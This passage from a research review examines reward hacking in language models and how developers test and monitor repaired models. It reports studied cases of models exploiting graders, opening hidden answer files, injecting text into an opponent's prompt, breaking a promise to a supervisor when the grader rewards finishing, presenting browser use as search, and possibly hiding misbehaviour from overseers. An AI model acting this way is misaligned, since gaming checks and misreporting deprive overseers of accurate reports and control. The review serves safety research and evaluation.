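Another possible explanation is the number and variety of exploits. If one or two tricks always work, a model might come to represent itself as a cheat, while a model that needs a different trick for each task might learn only the tricks. This matches the table, but Yudelson and Ivanov proposed it after seeing their results. They had expected a model that has to think up a new exploit each time to learn something more general than one that repeats a memorised exploit. They also doubt that their environments were more varied than Anthropic's, where broad misalignment did appear. In School of Reward Hacks, GPT-4.1 became broadly misaligned only after training on exploits in many kinds of task, which is also evidence against this explanation. But those tasks went well beyond programming, while Yudelson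 and Ivanov varied the exploits almost entirely within software.

Prior information about exploits could affect what else a model learns from using them, because documents and hints give it a concept of "reward hacking", which it may already associate with bad behaviour. A model that finds an exploit unaided might treat it as just another way to finish the job. The best evidence that prior information matters comes from an extra experiment in *Shallow Beliefs*, in which Llama was trained on about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as judging actions mainly by their consequences. Neither these documents nor RL on the exploits changed the model's ethical reasoning much on its own. After both, the model gave justifications based on consequences significantly more often.

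The same study found that documents can also increase wider misbehaviour. Llama models given favourable accounts of reward hacking scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for wider misbehaviour after learning to exploit, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models given only hints. The documents had raised the score somewhat before RL, but it also rose substantially during RL.

Prior information can't be the whole explanation, though. The model in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues was given only the programming problems, with no description of the exploits, and it still gave misaligned answers more often as training went on. The researchers did not report results on the same questions for a model trained with the flaws closed, so some of that increase could have come from ordinary RL.

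Finally, Yudelson and Ivanov may have trained their models too little or with unsuitable settings. They had trouble training Kimi, and GPT-OSS began producing random text near the end of its run, which they discarded. But Llama became misaligned within 24 steps, and its score stopped rising once it exploited nearly every problem. Many more steps would have added little, because nearly every answer already earned full marks and the training algorithm had almost nothing left to reinforce. A varied set of environments may still need more training than a simple one before a model learns what the exploits have in common.

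None of these explanations accounts for all the results on its own, and the experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Researchers also have less reason to publish a run in which nothing unusual happened, so the published cases may make broad misalignment look more common than it is.

### Ability and inclination in different model families

How far exploiting spreads also varies between models. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13.

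Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. The two models had similar ability but differed in how readily they used it. Fine-tuning mostly made them more reliable at exploits they could already find when told to look. The exception was replacing part of the program with a fake version, which both models managed only after fine-tuning.

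These results help to interpret Yudelson and Ivanov's work. GPT-OSS belongs to the model family in which a tendency to exploit coding problems spreads most easily, yet the larger model showed almost no wider misbehaviour after RL. A tendency to exploit can therefore generalise widely without becoming a tendency to do harm.

EleutherAI also found that smaller Qwen 3 models learned to exploit very slowly in RL, if at all, unless prompted to. For *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* (2026), EleutherAI altered Qwen3-8B before RL to make it more inclined to exploit graders. Within tens of steps, the altered model exploited almost every time when the training set was rich in three types of exploit, but not when those types were sparse. Developers therefore can't assume that a model family is safe just because an earlier version learned to exploit slowly, since behaviour also depends on what the model learned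 before RL and how often exploits are rewarded.

### Tricks, reward-seeking and bad character

"Generalised tendency" could mean several things, and a patch would affect each differently. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, distinguishes habits from goals. A habit is a trick that training has reinforced, such as copying expected answers into a program. A reward-seeker has the goal of scoring highly on its current task, and chooses whatever method it expects to achieve that. Redwood suspects that tricks are less dangerous because they involve less ambition and depend more on familiar conditions.

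Both differ from the bad character that Wang and colleagues found in models trained on insecure code. A reward-seeker has no particular reason to praise dictators when nobody is grading it. OpenAI found that, as RL progressed, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task would be graded or overseen, which it calls metagaming. It found no sign in this reasoning of the "bad boy" persona seen after training on bad answers, and successful exploits remained very rare.

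The differences matter most after a patch.

| What the model learned | On the patched task | On a new task with another flaw | In conversation that nobody grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricks | The blocked trick fades | It tries familiar tricks and seldom invents others | Little change |
| Reward-seeking | Exploiting stops quickly | It looks for whatever now earns reward | Hard to predict |
| Bad character | Exploiting may stop | It may exploit or cause other harm | Misbehaviour can continue |

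If a model has learned only separate tricks, developers can repair it by closing the flaws those tricks exploit, though any flaw they miss remains a risk. A model that has learned a general tendency to misbehave needs retraining outside the patched task, although it is not necessarily harder to repair. Training on a few good examples largely corrected the insecure-code models, but researchers have not yet shown that this works as well on a tendency learned by exploiting rewards.

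If a model has learned to seek reward, a patch could look more effective than it is. As Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) explains, such a model has already learned to pursue a score, so it mainly has to learn what now earns one. It could switch to honest work after very little retraining, or perhaps after just reading a description of the new reward. A developer would see a fast and nearly complete recovery, but the model would still be aiming for the score and would exploit the next flaw it found.

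The coding model trained by Beigi and colleagues behaved somewhat like this, in that its cheating fell and returned quickly as the reward changed. Its reasoning had also changed before the patch. At step 40 of the original training, it defended 82% of a fixed set of cheating solutions as correct and acknowledged 11% as wrong. After training continued on the flawed reward to step 200, it defended 14% and acknowledged 74% as wrong. The model had learned to distinguish what solved the problem from what would pass. But this doesn't prove reward-seeking, since a model that had only kept its old tricks could also have returned to them quickly.

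The same experiment also suggests why correcting a reward may leave this knowledge in place. The model could still explain exploits after training on the correct reward, but it lost much of this ability when trained on random rewards. Within 70 steps, the share of cheating solutions it could explain fell from 0.74 towards 0.15, the level in an honest model. Predicting what a test will accept also helps a model pass it honestly, so a correct reward may keep reinforcing the skill that made cheating possible. Random rewards are no use as a repair, because they do not train the model to solve the problems.

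Redwood Research also worries about developers repeatedly training against the misbehaviour they can see. This removes models that grab reward openly, but it may favour ones that care more about staying in use and will give up some reward to avoid detection. Redwood presents this as speculation about future systems, and the coding experiments don't demonstrate it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to test for reward-seeking directly.

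The models trained by Yudelson and Ivanov are closest to the first row of the table, with some signs of the second. They used familiar exploits in new settings and occasionally invented others, but they seldom searched for exploits. In the maze, a model usually cheated once it had found the file that set its reward, so an equally inclined but more persistent model would have cheated more often. A set of learned exploits that looks harmless in one generation of agents could therefore lead to much more cheating in the next, even if training has not made the newer agents more inclined to cheat.

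## Testing a repaired model and monitoring it afterwards

A model can show no exploits on the patched task whether it has learned separate tricks, reward-seeking or a bad character. To find out which fault remains, developers also have to test it outside that task. Four tests are useful, though each can mislead.

| Test | A bad result suggests | But it could also mean | A clean result could also mean |
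|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the patched task | The patch left a way to exploit it | The new check rejects honest work | The model lost only the opportunity |
| Try held-out exploits | Exploiting has generalised | The model exploited such tasks before the flawed training | The exploit was too hard to find |
| Vary the feature a proxy goal might follow | The model has a proxy goal | The model can't do the changed task | Developers varied the wrong feature |
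| Repeat neutral questions with cues from the flawed training | Some misalignment remains in that context | The cue provokes bad answers from any model | Developers chose the wrong cue |

### Running the four tests

Developers should check the patch before rerunning the patched task. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) counts a new test as a repair only if the reference solution passes it and the exploit fails it. When language models wrote the new tests, the reference solution failed 61.9% of them. A test that rejects correct solutions would reduce both exploiting and honest success, so the patch would look effective if developers measured only the exploit rate. A falling score can also mislead, because later answers in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* often scored poorly but still used the old exploit.

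*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, recommends that reports of reward hacking state whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. To test a repaired model, developers also need to reopen the loophole. They can check, without further training, whether the model still uses the exploit, or they can resume training with the flaw open, as Beigi and colleagues did, to measure how quickly the model relearns it.

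Held-out exploits should come from more than one field, because learning to exploit one can increase exploits in another. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a model trained to exploit coding tasks. Its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing had rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of coding exploits from 4.2% to 28.3%. More than half of the first model's sycophancy predated the training, so its final rate alone would overstate the effect.

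Testing a repaired model on one held-out exploit is not enough, because a model that avoids one exploit may still use another. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in text-based games so that a program could detect their use, for example when a model opened a file containing the answer. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden answer files, but it exploited bugs in the games' code in 28% of sessions. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60% of sessions but inserted text into the opponent's prompt in only 5.7%.

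The exploit also has to be easy enough to find. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 always read the answer to a word puzzle when the prompt told them where it was, and never did when they had to look for it. If developers had tested only the hidden version, both models would have looked honest. Most models also used exploits more often as the games got harder, so easy tasks can understate how often a model does so. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may sometimes open a file out of curiosity, not to cheat.

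When developers vary a feature of a task to look for a proxy goal, a low score alone is not enough evidence of one, because the model may be unable to do the changed task. A proxy goal is more likely if the model skilfully does something else, as the CoinRun agent did.

Developers can test whether a cue triggers bad answers by asking pairs of questions that differ only in the cue, such as the road trip and fishing trip questions from Dubiński and colleagues. Developers should also give the cue to a model without the harmful training, to check that the cue alone doesn't cause bad answers.

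Even so, a clean result covers only the prompts that developers tried. *Countdown-Code* concluded from its test of inoculation prompting that the exploiting was not "deeply internalized". But it tested the models only with the exact training prompt and without it, so they might still exploit when given a similar prompt.

The tests are most informative in combination. If the model no longer exploits the patched task but uses familiar exploits elsewhere, the repair probably did not remove the exploits it had learned. If it also searches for unfamiliar exploits but answers neutral questions normally, reward-seeking is more likely than broad misalignment. Misaligned answers to neutral questions suggest a broader fault. If those answers appear only with a cue, the repair may have missed the context in which the model learned the behaviour.

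### How many clean answers are enough

If a model gives bad answers at a rate p, the chance that n independent answers are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n are clean, the 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, calls this the rule of three. Dubiński and colleagues collected 800 answers from each model, so a clean result would give an upper bound of about 3/800, or 0.375%.

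The table applies the same formula to the two rates for their retrained GPT-4o, about 0.04% on plain questions and 0.41% with a coding cue.

| True rate | Chance that 800 answers are all clean | Answers needed for a 95% chance of at least one bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 73% | About 7,500 |
| 0.41% | 4% | About 730 |

The right cue therefore helped as much as asking ten times as many questions. The upper bound is also easy to misread. A developer with 800 clean answers to the plain questions could reasonably rule out rates above 0.375% only for plain questions, because the rate with the coding cue was higher.

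The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, but 800 answers to eight questions do not cover 800 different situations. In one retrained GPT-4o model, Dubiński and colleagues found substantial misalignment on only two of the eight questions when they added the coding cue. If a fault affects a quarter of all possible questions, eight questions chosen at random will miss it 10% of the time (0.75⁸), however often developers repeat them.

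*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives a similar warning about AI developers' published results. Some results count repeated attempts at one task, while others count tasks that a model solved at least once in up to 30 attempts. Neither count can simply be treated as a number of independent trials. A reported rate of 0% may not mean zero events if the developer doesn't give the number of trials or explain the rounding.

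The one advantage of clustered failures is that developers can concentrate their tests where failures are likely. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that this kind of targeted sampling saves more effort when failures are more concentrated on particular inputs.

Good test prompts should produce different results in acceptable and risky models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a likelihood ratio, the chance of a clean result from a risky model divided by the chance of one from an acceptable model. If the risky model gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time and the acceptable one 0.05%, the ratio after 520 clean answers is 0.77, which is almost no evidence either way.

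If a more skilful test draws harmful behaviour from the risky model 90% of the time and from the acceptable one 10% of the time, a single clean attempt gives a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. The ordinary prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence. But if the test succeeds 90% of the time against both models, a clean attempt provides no evidence. To find prompts for checking a repair, developers could keep a copy of the unrepaired model and look for prompts that often draw bad answers from it, but not from a model that never had the flaw.

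### Estimating a rate too low to count

Once a repair has made a known failure very rare, developers can estimate its rate by making the failure common again in a modified model. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz did this in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) with Qwen3-8B, which they had fine-tuned to write code that compares secret tokens safely. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Typically, neither the original nor the fine-tuned model failed even once in 2,000 runs, so counting failures could not show whether the fine-tuning had helped.

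The method compares the probabilities that the original model, M, and the fine-tuned model, N, give to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It then shifts the probabilities away from the fine-tuned model:

log p_α = log p_M + α(log p_M − log p_N) − log Z

Here Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. An α of −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and an α of 0 gives the original. Positive values move past the original, away from the fine-tuned model, and make the failure more common. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 runs failed. The researchers used the token probabilities in those failures to calculate the slope of the log failure rate with respect to α, then extrapolated linearly to 0 and −1.

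Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates the researchers had measured directly. With about 1,000 labelled runs, the method could estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. It needs access to both models' token probabilities, and the estimate is wrong if the slope changes along the way. It applies only to a failure and prompts that developers have already specified, so it cannot reveal a cue they have overlooked.

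### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeking model is harder to expose than the CoinRun agent, because what it follows is its own belief about what the grader wants. While the grader rewards what developers intend, this model and a well-intentioned one behave identically, and broader training may not separate them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore change the belief and see whether the behaviour follows. In a typical test, they:

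1. Train one copy of the model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, in which an automatic grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another.
2. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often they use each style.

One pair of styles was list comprehensions and for-loops, two ways of building a list in Python. The measure is how often the model uses comprehensions when the grader supposedly prefers them and users prefer loops, minus how often it uses them when the preferences are reversed. A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader's supposed preference over the users'.

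The grader's and users' preferences have to conflict. In early trials the documents described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that others shared it, so a model that switched to comprehensions might have been trying to please users. The documents also never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for two versions, but the version meant to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and the researchers think the training to please users only partly overcame this.

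Researchers tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run that trained its abilities but included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. Its choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, so the later snapshots had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

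The same method can test honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the work. Some versions of the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others swapped the two preferences.

| o3 snapshot | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
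|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot would have looked very honest to anyone who tested it only when it believed that honesty earned reward.

Exploiting flawed rewards also made models more reward-seeking. Redwood Research supplied versions of GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to exploit coding tests in RL. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original GPT-OSS model to 86 in the exploiting version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. The documents did not mention the exploits the models had learned, so those tricks alone would not explain the change. Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misbehaviour when they trained the same two base models to exploit flawed rewards, which makes it more plausible that exploiting can increase reward-seeking without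 giving a model a bad character.

Højmark and colleagues suggest tracking the gap during training as an early warning of reward hacking. Developers could also measure it before and after a patch, although the researchers did not test this. If the model stopped exploiting the patched task but the gap stayed large, the patch would probably have changed only the model's beliefs about what earns reward. A small gap would be harder to interpret. The researchers had to revise their procedure many times to get reliable results, so a small gap in a new model could mean that the documents had not had their intended effect. Most of the tasks were short and simple, and the trend during RL comes from a single training run.

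### Repeated exploits in one session

A model can also become more likely to exploit a flaw without any change to its parameters. Roth and colleagues had GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each play 20 sessions of ten Wordle games, keeping their memory of earlier games within a session. A file containing the answer was hidden among other files. The models often played several games before first opening it, but once they had, they almost always opened it again. Two other models never opened it.

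The model may have repeated the exploit because it remembered where the file was and that reading it had worked, which is a simpler explanation than the researchers' description of hacking as "addictive". Some of the difference would also arise even if a first exploit had no effect on later games, because most of the games that follow a first exploit come from the sessions and models most prone to exploit.

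Developers can separate the effect of context from a lasting change by starting a new session with an empty memory. If exploiting falls back to its earlier rate, the old session's contents had raised it, and clearing the memory is enough to correct it. A tendency learned in training would remain, because training changes the model's parameters. Games within a session are not independent, so developers should count sessions, not games, when they calculate an upper bound on the rate of exploiting. If a model exploits in none of 20 sessions, its true rate could still be as high as about 14% of sessions, at 95% confidence.

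### Monitoring when the cause is unknown

When developers cannot find the cause of a bad behaviour, or cannot retrain the model straight away, they can still monitor the model in use and block or review the behaviour when it appears. Even a thoroughly tested model may need this, because a failure rate of 0.04% means 400 bad answers in a million.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere proposed a way to predict rare failures. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad answer. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew, so the researchers could forecast failures among up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

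OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes using real conversations instead. OpenAI removes the old model's last answer from each conversation, has the new model write a replacement, and checks the new answer for bad behaviour. After release, it compares its predictions with real use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, although the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

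Replaying real conversations could help test repaired models because the conversations contain cues that developers might not think to test. OpenAI gives the example of "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking in which GPT-5.1 used a web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. OpenAI found that replaying conversations would have revealed the behaviour before release. Models also seldom recognised the replayed conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost all of the traditional evaluations.

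However, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. People may also use a new model differently from how they used models in the old conversations. Outside researchers can try a similar approach with public data. In a separate test, OpenAI replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and looked for 19 kinds of bad behaviour. Its predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

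OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its own staff use. According to the trade publication IT Brief Australia, the system covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. None triggered the most serious alert level, meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. The monitor caught every case that employees had reported separately, and some they had not.

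If the monitor raises no serious alerts in ten million sessions, the rule of three puts the rate of such alerts below about 3 in ten million. The rate of serious misbehaviour could be higher if the monitor misses some of it. If it recognises only half, the upper bound doubles to about 6 in ten million. It is reassuring if the monitor's results match employees' reports, but this does not show how much the monitor misses, since people report only what they notice.

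The monitor reviewed sessions after the fact, so it could limit further harm but not prevent the first harmful action. A faster monitor could check each action before the agent carries it out. Neither monitor changes the model's parameters. If a model would misbehave in 400 of a million conversations and a monitor blocks 90% of those cases, 40 still get through, and all 400 would if the monitor were removed.

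Monitoring can also help developers find the cause, as it did when OpenAI counted mentions of goblins. Developers can retrain the model on flagged cases, but they should keep some kinds of flagged case out of the training data. Otherwise, a later fall in alerts might mean only that the model has learned to handle the cases it trained on.
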